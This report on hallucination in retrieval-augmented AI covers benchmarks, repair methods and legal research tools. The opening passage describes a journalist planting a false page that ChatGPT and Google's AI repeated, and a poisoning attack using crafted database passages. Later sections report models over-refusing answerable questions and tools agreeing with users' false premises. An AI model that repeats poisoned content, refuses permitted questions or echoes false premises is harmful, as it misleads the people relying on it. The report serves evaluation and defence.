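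Other pages are false on purpose. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes planting one in about 20 minutes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the page was a post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. It cited results from an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's AI then told people who asked that Germain was the champion.

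This was a single stunt, so it can't establish an error rate. It was also unusually likely to succeed, because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. As in Setiawan's experiment, one page supplied an answer and nothing else in the results contradicted it. The models' training data presumably hadn't given them a different champion either, and ClashEval suggests that models are most likely to adopt a document's answer when they assign a low probability to their own. The same conditions could hold for a little-known company or a new product, where someone has more to gain from a false page.

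Gizmodo later found that Google's AI had begun to answer that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and that ChatGPT had apparently dropped the claim too. But correcting one famous example doesn't protect against the next false page. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and that a Cornell Tech paper shows why these policies are hard to enforce at the source.

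One common tactic is for a company to publish a list of the best products and put its own first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a sign of progress against this tactic, with Google's AI summaries now citing such lists 38% less often. In 83% of the AI answers that did cite one, the company's name did not appear, so a page cited as a source does not necessarily succeed in promoting its main claim.

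Private collections are vulnerable too if outsiders can add to them. Setiawan cites an attack in which researchers inserted five crafted passages per question into a database and got the answer they wanted more than 90% of the time.

### How much the remedies help

Training a model to abstain can work, but it reduces the number of correct answers. Joren and colleagues trained the small open model Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". On Musique, it then abstained on only about 2% of questions, compared with 12% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. Trust-Align 3B, which other researchers trained to abstain, did much better in DeclineCraft. It abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

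Some commercial models show a similar trade-off. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained whenever the retrieved texts contradicted each other, while many other models relied on only one of the texts. But it also declined to answer 26% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A separate check of whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question doesn't require changing the model. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld answers whose predicted risk of error was above a chosen level. This raised accuracy among the remaining answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain over using confidence alone was smaller where the model was usually wrong, and zero for Gemma on the Musique dataset. Most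 such tests score one answer per question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the text only partly covers, so the model should answer some parts and decline others.

Searching again makes it more likely that the model has enough text to answer the question. A newer system from Google checks the retrieved text and a draft answer against the question, lists what is missing and searches for it. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) reports that this system raises accuracy by up to 34% over a standard system. It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even though it had to choose among four document collections.

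In DeclineCraft, letting models search up to two more times lowered the rate at which they admitted ignorance on unanswerable questions from 56.4% to 46.4%, and raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the extra searches improve overall results only when more than about 93% of questions are answerable. Google's system might do better because it has a dedicated check for gaps, but its accuracy score doesn't show how it behaves when every search fails.

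Checks against the model's memory can catch some false passages. Setiawan had models answer again without the passages and abstain if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the first one. This cut responses to the false passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, which is hard to avoid because retrieval is most useful when the model's memory is wrong. Checking whether the passages contradicted the remembered answer kept more correct answers, but it failed when the memory and the false passage contained the same error.

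Wu and colleagues compared how confident the model was with and without the document, and kept the answer with the higher relative confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy on ClashEval rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. False documents overrode its correct answers about two-thirds less often, but it ignored correct documents four times as often. These figures imply that the method helps only if false documents that contradict something the model remembers correctly are at least a third as common as correct documents that contradict something it remembers wrongly. ClashEval contains many false documents by design. A search for obscure facts probably returns far fewer, so the method could cause more errors there than it prevents.

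Restricting search to trusted sources should reduce the number of false pages retrieved, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other safeguards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches trusted archives first and the open web only if those fail. The system also filters the documents, checks each claim and refuses to answer if it finds no support. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of the same small model without retrieval on up to 83.7% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Any of these steps could have produced the gain, and the system still tended to accept false premises in questions. Research in neurology has tested restricted sources more directly.

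A restricted collection will also lack some answers that the open web has. In the invented system with a 14% error rate, if the restriction cut the share of questions for which search finds enough text from 80% to 75%, the error rate would rise by 2.25 percentage points. To be worthwhile, the restriction would have to reduce errors from false pages by more than that.

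## When the right passage is found and the answer still departs from it

A model can have all the text it needs and still write something the text doesn't support. In late 2025, several leading models made unsupported claims in more than 10% of their summaries of long articles. Many of these errors are added details rather than contradictions, and some of the added details are true. The measured rate depends heavily on which judge is used. In one experiment, rewriting unsupported claims lowered the share of faulty answers by 28 percentage points according to one automated judge and by 1.5 points according to another.

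### Five ways to depart from a source

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six 2023 models for *RAGTruth* and paid annotators to mark every phrase that the supplied text did not support. All the examples in the table come from this collection.

| Kind of error | In the source | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | About 500 badly injured people went to Kathmandu for treatment, most of them by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
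| Added detail | A customer praises a restaurant's happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |
| Merged facts | A couple divorced in 1968, and the ex-wife met the surviving Beatles at a premiere in 2006 | The couple later reconciled and attended the premiere |
| Dropped qualification | 3D ultrasounds work best at 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come at 24 to 30 weeks | The best pictures come at 20 to 32 weeks |
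| Inference stated as fact | A recipe calls for stirring onions into mashed potatoes | Stir in cooked onions |

The divorced husband was apparently John Lennon, who died in 1980 and so can't have attended the premiere. A model working from several passages can combine facts from different documents in the same way.

Niu and colleagues used a coarser scheme that separated conflicts with the source from baseless information, meaning anything the source didn't contain. They also marked each error as evident or subtle. The ultrasound error was an evident conflict, and the word "cooked" was subtle baseless information. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions.

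### Error rates in RAGTruth

The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarized news articles, and described restaurants and bars using customer reviews and data from the review site Yelp. Two annotators labeled each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were wrong. The table shows the share of responses with at least one unsupported phrase.

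| Model | Questions | News summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 5.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 22.5% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 65.4% | 92.7% |

Across all six models, 43.1% of responses were faulty, but the four open models produced about nine-tenths of those. Some errors on the questions may also have occurred because the three passages didn't always contain the answer.

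The high rates for business descriptions are partly due to empty fields in the Yelp data. Models often treated an empty field as a "no", as if a blank Wi-Fi entry meant that a bar had no Wi-Fi. Such errors account for 209 of the 354 phrases that annotators marked in GPT-4's descriptions. A developer could probably prevent most of them by removing empty fields from the input.

A stronger model's errors may be harder to spot. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how closely the sentences in RAGTruth's answers resembled the retrieved passages. Llama 2's unsupported answers resembled the passages less than its sound ones did, while GPT-4's unsupported answers resembled them more. One faulty answer, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, got a perfect similarity score because it followed the wording of the passages. The evidence is thin, because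 GPT-4 made errors in only 4.4% of the answers Shen used, which would leave about six faulty ones in the test set of 146. But if the pattern is real, software that looks for answers unlike their sources will miss the errors of the best models.

### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they summarize documents. The whole document is in the prompt, so errors in the summary can't come from failed retrieval. HalluHard's content-grounding failures, by contrast, include cases where the model couldn't open the source.

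Vectara tells each model to write a concise summary using only the article, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. A classifier trained for this one task, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara chose HHEM over a general language model because general models are slow and expensive as judges and may share the weaknesses of the models they grade. The hallucination rate covers only the articles that a model summarized, so the leaderboard also shows how often each model declined.

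Leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1% on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* in August 2025, too close together to rank them usefully. In November 2025, Vectara replaced the test's 1,000 short documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. About half are complex texts, such as a chip manual's instructions for setting a device's boot order.

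The rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

The higher rates did not mean that the models had become less accurate, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail a whole summary and longer summaries contain more claims. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries. A model that gets one claim in 500 wrong would fail about 1% of summaries with five claims but almost 10% of summaries with fifty. Vectara did find higher rates on longer articles, and also on more complex ones. A model therefore has no single rate of departing from its source, and a buyer would have to ask how long and how technical the documents are.

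### Why reasoning models often did worse

Many of the models above 10% reason at length before they answer. Vectara had already studied hallucination in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek developed from its earlier model V3. Xu and Mendelevitch's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 on the old documents. Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reports that the gap also appeared when three language models judged the summaries, so it was not just a quirk of HHEM.

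Xu and Mendelevitch concluded that R1 tends to "overhelp" by adding correct information that the source doesn't contain. Vectara checked a sample of summaries and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's, but in 33 of those the additions were true. For V3, the additions were true in 7 of 19. That leaves 13 R1 summaries and 12 V3 summaries with false or otherwise harmful additions. Vectara warns that the way it chose the sample may have inflated R1's share of true additions. Even so, the gap between the two models would probably have been much smaller on a test of factuality than on this test of faithfulness.

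Reasoning itself may not be to blame. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Mendelevitch attributed the problem to DeepSeek's fine-tuning, saying it had improved reasoning without preserving other abilities. Some reasoning models also do well on FaithJudge, a newer Vectara test that uses a language model as a judge and gives it examples of errors marked by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced the test to address limitations in existing detectors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason, with the lowest hallucination rates, at 6.3% and 6.7%. A later version of R1 was at 9.8%, while GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, was at 15.9%. FaithJudge also covers question answering and business descriptions, so its rates aren't directly comparable with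 HHEM's, but they don't suggest that reasoning generally makes models less faithful.

### Does a sound inference count as an error?

Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so a summary that adds the word "cooked" to the onions breaks the rules even if the cook would have cooked them. Niu and colleagues were equally strict, reasoning that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and that developers usually tell RAG systems not to state facts without a source. But they tagged additions that might be true separately, so that other researchers could leave them out.

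In RAGTruth, 13.5% of the phrases marked as errors are additions that may be true, and another 11.5% come from misreading empty fields. Excluding both would remove up to a quarter of the errors overall and up to two-thirds of those in GPT-4's business descriptions.

The strict rule suits an insurer or a law firm that must trace every statement to a document, because a true statement with no source still fails that check. It suits an ordinary reader less well. If an article reports that sales fell from 10 million to 8 million, describing that as a 20% fall in a summary requires an inference, but few readers would call it a fabrication. It is also hard to cut a long article to a fifth of its length without drawing any conclusions from it.

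Vectara has a commercial interest in the stricter definition. It sells access to HHEM and to a program that corrects hallucinations, and its post about the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. That doesn't make the results wrong. The company publishes its prompt and scoring rule but keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them and also stops outsiders from checking how many of the failed summaries contain anything false.

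### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, part of Google's suite of factuality tests, supplies the text, as Vectara's test does. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge the response, which fails if any claim that needs support from the document lacks it. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

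The judges also fail answers that are too vague to be useful. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a response that explains a fall in revenue by saying only that the company faced challenges.

The table compares Grounding scores with scores on FACTS Parametric, where models answer short questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
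| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash recalls less than half as many facts as Gemini 3 Pro but does about as well at keeping to a document. Recall depends on how much a model retained from training, and small models retain less. Keeping to a document requires a model to find the relevant lines, report them accurately and add nothing else. Knowing more facts doesn't help with this and may hurt, as it apparently did with DeepSeek-R1, because the model has more to add. A general-knowledge leaderboard is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants answers from its own manuals.

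The judges make many mistakes, so a Grounding score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of the answers contain fabrications. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses, 79% of which people had rated as grounded. The precision and recall they report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the grounded responses and caught 49% of the ungrounded ones, while GPT-5 passed 73% and caught 68%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model did, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded responses.

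If the judges made mistakes at those rates on every model, a model whose answers were all grounded in the document would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the maximum. A model whose answers were all ungrounded would still score about 42%, which is more than o3 got. Either the judges failed many of o3's answers for vagueness or they are harsher on some models than on others. The scores are better for spotting large differences between models than for estimating how often any of them fabricates.

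### Repairing unsupported claims

Software that finds an unsupported claim can delete, replace or rewrite it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared these options on responses from the RAGTruth corpus. They trained a version of Llama 2 on the corpus to detect errors, and it flagged 916 of 2,700 responses. RAGTruth's annotators had found errors in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 faulty responses, which therefore went unrepaired.

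A program split the flagged responses into 7,926 claims, and a second model, Qwen2.5 32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The system tried to repair the 3,014 claims that scored below 50%. One was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The article being summarized supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim. Replacement swapped it for the closest passage in the article, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison". Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison". If a rewrite failed a check against the source, the system tried a replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

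Three language models then judged the results. The table shows the share of the 916 responses in which each judge found at least one unsupported phrase, and how much of the text remained.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judge: Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
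| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of how much each one helps differ widely. Rewriting lowered the rate by 28.4 points according to Qwen, 20.9 according to Llama and 1.5 according to Gemma. Deletion lowered it by 39.2, 26.1 and 4.3 points, respectively. Qwen also estimated which claims needed repair, so its scores may be biased toward the results of those choices.

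Gemma's reductions are small mostly because it is such a strict judge. A single phrase is enough to fail a response, and Gemma failed 97.7% of the 176 responses in which RAGTruth's annotators had found nothing wrong. Even if repair had made every response as clean as those 176, Gemma's failure rate would have fallen only from 99.2% to 97.7%, the same rate as after rewriting.

The larger reductions need similar caution. Before any repair, Qwen flagged errors in 74.4% of the 176 responses that human annotators had marked as clean, and Llama flagged errors in 78.4%. After rewriting, they flagged only 65.2% and 70.5% of all 916 responses. By their standards, the repaired responses were better than the untouched clean ones. The annotators may have missed some errors, but part of the measured gain probably comes from removing text that was fine. GPT-4 Turbo was similarly strict in a 2024 test by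 Niu and colleagues. It caught 97.9% of the faulty responses, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were faulty.

Deletion achieved its lower rates by removing more than a third of the text, much of which was sound. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 2,584 of the claims sent for repair to the human annotations. Of these, 1,549 contained no marked error, so deletion discarded about three sound claims for every two unsupported ones. In the 176 clean responses, deletion removed a quarter of the text on average. Replacement keeps more of the text but sometimes changes its meaning. In one restaurant description, it swapped a claim about the ambiance for a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The researchers did not test whether readers found any of the repaired responses more useful.

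A system can choose between complete answers instead of editing them. Niu and colleagues took two responses to each of 450 requests, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and kept one only if their trained detector found no error in it. This cut the share of faulty responses to 4.8%, compared with 9.8% when choosing at random, and left only two requests unanswered. Annotators had already labeled all the responses, so these rates don't depend on an automated judge. With Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the same method cut the rate from 52.4% to 19.3% but left 122 of the 450 requests unanswered.

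## Legal research tools

Legal publishers made unusually specific promises about retrieval, and anyone with access to a law library can check the tools' answers. Magesh and colleagues tested the leading products on demanding questions in spring 2024 and measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse on the same questions, but a popular comparison exaggerates the difference.

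### What the companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both launched AI research tools in late 2023. In Thomson Reuters' *Legal research meets generative AI*, a Westlaw executive said the company avoided hallucinations, meaning plausible but completely false responses, by relying on Westlaw's own content and building in checks. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, told customers that its assistant "does not make up facts".

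LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real case from Virginia with an opinion by another judge. LexisNexis later said its promise for a second version of the tool was "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations.

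### Questions, grading and results

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions of four kinds.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one federal circuit accommodate a disabled worker's difficult commute? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a given 1994 case? |
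| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that government negligence can violate due process? (It can't.) |

The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the products look bad. They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person, who had not seen the first three graders' verdicts, regraded 48 answers and agreed with them on 85%, which is reasonable for open-ended legal questions.

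Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A cited source had to be law that governs the question. An answer that faithfully repeated a retrieved case still counted as a hallucination if a higher court had overruled that case. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
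|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, had the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. With about 200 questions, the margin of error is five percentage points for the two 17% rates and between six and seven for Westlaw's 33%.

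Without retrieval, GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so its rate was above 33% and Lexis+ AI's was at most about half of that. But this was not a paired comparison, because LexisNexis adds its own search, instructions and checks, and may use a different model. Westlaw's tool offers something closer to a paired comparison, since it appears to run on GPT-4. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Westlaw's tool nor Ask Practical Law AI was significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so much of their advantage came from answering fewer questions.

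The instructions may also have raised GPT-4's rate. To get answers comparable to those of the legal tools, the researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". A model that must cite cases from memory and is discouraged from expressing doubt is likely to invent some.

Answer length explains part of the gap in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and one error is enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%, closing roughly half the gap.

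### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Practical Law is a collection of guides, templates and checklists, and its AI tool doesn't search case law. A critic quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) told the researchers to test the actual research tool. Emily Colbert, who runs Practical Law, wrote in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had designed the tool to decline questions outside its collection, including many of those in the study.

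This explains the incomplete answers well, but it is a weaker defense of the complete ones, nearly half of which were wrong or wrongly sourced. Magesh and colleagues also say Thomson Reuters refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they released their results. Colbert says the company provided access in the days before publication.

The researchers then put the same questions to Westlaw's tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that it hallucinated at double the rate of LexisNexis's product. The critics had been right that Westlaw's tool was better suited to the questions than Ask Practical Law AI, since it answered 42% accurately, compared with 20%, but it also hallucinated twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

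Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Westlaw, responded that internal tests had found the tool about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with the study's 42%. The figures could both be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and didn't count a correct answer as accurate if it lacked citations. They do not claim to have measured the error rate in ordinary use. But they published their questions and grading rules, whereas the 90% comes from the company's internal testing.

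Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed replacing "hallucinations", which many people use only for fabrications, with "errors" or "inaccuracies". He also argued that the debate had ignored how much harm errors do and how useful a flawed answer can still be. The change in wording is reasonable, since many of the study's errors involved real cases. A lawyer may also find a flawed answer a useful starting point, and Magesh and colleagues agree that the tools can help at that stage. Neither point supports the earlier claim that Westlaw avoids false answers.

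LexisNexis used the first results in its advertising. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters' product. That is true of Ask Practical Law AI, but Lexis+ AI was accurate only about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's research tool.

These results are dated because all the tests took place between March and May 2024, although the study appeared in a journal in 2025 and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) still recommends it to lawyers. HalluHard reuses many of the study's questions, and they remain hard for newer models with web search.

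### Why 69–88% is the wrong baseline

A popular comparison of AI hallucination rates on legal questions uses figures from different studies, which had different questions and models. The rates were 69% to 88% without retrieval and 17% to 33% with it, which would be a relative reduction of 52% to 81% if the studies were comparable.

The higher range, 69% to 88%, comes from Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), which announced early results for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) later added GPT-4, which hallucinated 58% of the time. The range therefore omits the best model in the study, even if it is used only to describe models without retrieval.

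Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 published cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts. They spread the sample across years and regions, so it includes many cases that few people discuss. They asked the models for details such as a case's citation, the author of its majority opinion, or whether the court upheld the decision under appeal. The headline rates cover only questions whose answers the researchers could check against existing records.

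For harder questions, such as what a case's central holding was (the legal rule it established), researchers asked each model twice with some randomness turned on. If the two answers contradicted each other, at least one had to be false. This method misses any error that a model repeats, so the error rate it gives, 63% for central holdings, is a minimum.

Naming the author of an obscure opinion is about the hardest task for a model working from memory and about the easiest for one that can search a legal database. Only 30 of the 202 questions in the product study were simple factual ones. The rate without retrieval in the popular comparison therefore comes from questions on which retrieval should help most, while the rate with retrieval comes mainly from questions on which it should help less. Dahl and colleagues expected that connecting models to legal databases would "solve or at least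 mask" errors on their lookup questions.

The right baseline for the three products is GPT-4's rate on the same 202 questions. The older figures are still a useful measure of what models know about law. Law360 Canada reports that a British Columbia court quoted them in a case involving citations invented by ChatGPT, a use closer to what the study tested.

Dahl and colleagues also found that models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases, and that most models did much better on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. The missing-knowledge view predicts both results. But the models did little better than guessing when asked whether one case agreed with another. Retrieving both cases would not be enough to answer that question, because the model would still have to interpret them.

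### How the tools misread the law

The three products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and infer what went wrong. But an error could have several causes, and the researchers couldn't see exactly which passages each model received.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
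| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares of hallucinated answers by each product's overall hallucination rate gives the number per hundred questions. Poor search contributed to about eight hallucinated answers per hundred questions for Lexis+ AI and seven for Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to about five for Lexis+ AI and twenty for Westlaw. Westlaw's higher rate therefore seems to come almost entirely from how the model used the documents, although its longer answers also gave it more chances to misread them. This supports the changed-error view for Westlaw, while better search might have prevented more of Lexis+ AI's errors.

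In some of the reasoning errors, a tool reported the opposite of what a court had held. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Court had rejected that rule.

Other answers attributed a party's statement to the court. The opinion in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the online world Second Life, repeats Linden's announcement that it would recognize users' rights in what they created. Westlaw's tool presented this as the court's ruling. The announcement was in the retrieved opinion, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would mistake a defendant's public statement for law.

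Search can make a legal research tool more likely to present overturned law as current. When a court overturns a rule, its opinion usually describes the rule first, so a search for text about the rule may well return the opinion that ended it. Lexis+ AI described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as allowing police to search a car without a warrant for a driver's documents, but cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned *Arturo D.* The tool also described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

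Models also make mistakes about which courts outrank others. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska opinion did not mention that decision.

Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law with a red flag, but this safeguard may have backfired in its AI tool. The researchers never saw the tool cite a flagged case, but they repeatedly found answers that used a rule from one and gave no citation for it. They suspect that the system writes its answer first and adds citations afterward, leaving out flagged cases. If so, users see the bad law without the warning, and the claims most likely to be wrong are the hardest to check.

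Questions with false premises produced some of the strangest answers, but the tools were most accurate on them in the main test. In an earlier trial, Ask Practical Law AI accepted that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision establishing a right to same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), it attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. In the main test, Lexis+ AI corrected the claim that government negligence can violate due process. The grading raised accuracy on false-premise questions slightly, because only on these could an answer also pass by saying that no relevant sources had been found.

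### Eight legal systems in 2026

A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), varied the search method and the model separately. It examined eight research systems built from two retrievers and four models. The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and E5, which compares embeddings. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The study used 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's Civil Code.

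The researchers counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence did not support it. The table gives the share of claims that were hallucinated, followed by the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Retriever and model | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | Civil Code: claims | Civil Code: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
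| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest rate of unsupported claims on both laws, but a fifth of its GDPR answers still contained at least one. Its answers averaged 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers that long would contain at least one unsupported claim, which is close to the measured 20%. In most systems, the majority of faulty answers contained just one unsupported claim. A few contained many more, including one from GPT-5 with E5 that had nine.

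Which retriever worked better depended on the law and the model. Averaged across the four models, BM25 led to fewer faulty answers on the GDPR, and E5 led to fewer on the Civil Code. Switching from BM25 to E5 lowered GPT-4's share of faulty answers on both laws but raised GPT-5's, from 20% to 36% on the GDPR and from 8% to 22% on the Civil Code. GPT-5 may have drawn on its training to fill gaps in the text E5 retrieved, but the study did not test this. A developer who chose the best retriever and the best model separately could end up with a poor combination.

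Das and colleagues also report stricter rates, which should count only claims that the evidence contradicts, but some are higher than the ordinary rates. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the Civil Code, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6%, double the ordinary 8.3%. Contradicted claims can't outnumber all unsupported claims, so the two rates must be based on different labels or reference texts, which makes the strict rates hard to interpret.

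The researchers then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. They conclude that the main trends held, and Llama again had the highest rates. But GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the original Civil Code questions, now had unsupported claims in 34% of its answers, up from 8% and no better than Llama with E5. With 71 questions per law, the margin of error on the 34% is about 11 points, too small to explain the increase. GPT-4 with E5 did best on both laws, at 4% and 8.5%, so the ranking of systems evidently depends on who writes the questions.

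False premises were a bigger problem here than in the product study. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. GPT-5 with BM25 gave unsupported answers to 31% of the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR and 16% of the general ones. For GPT-4 with E5, the figures were 12% and zero. There were only 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR, and results on the Civil Code questions showed no consistent pattern.

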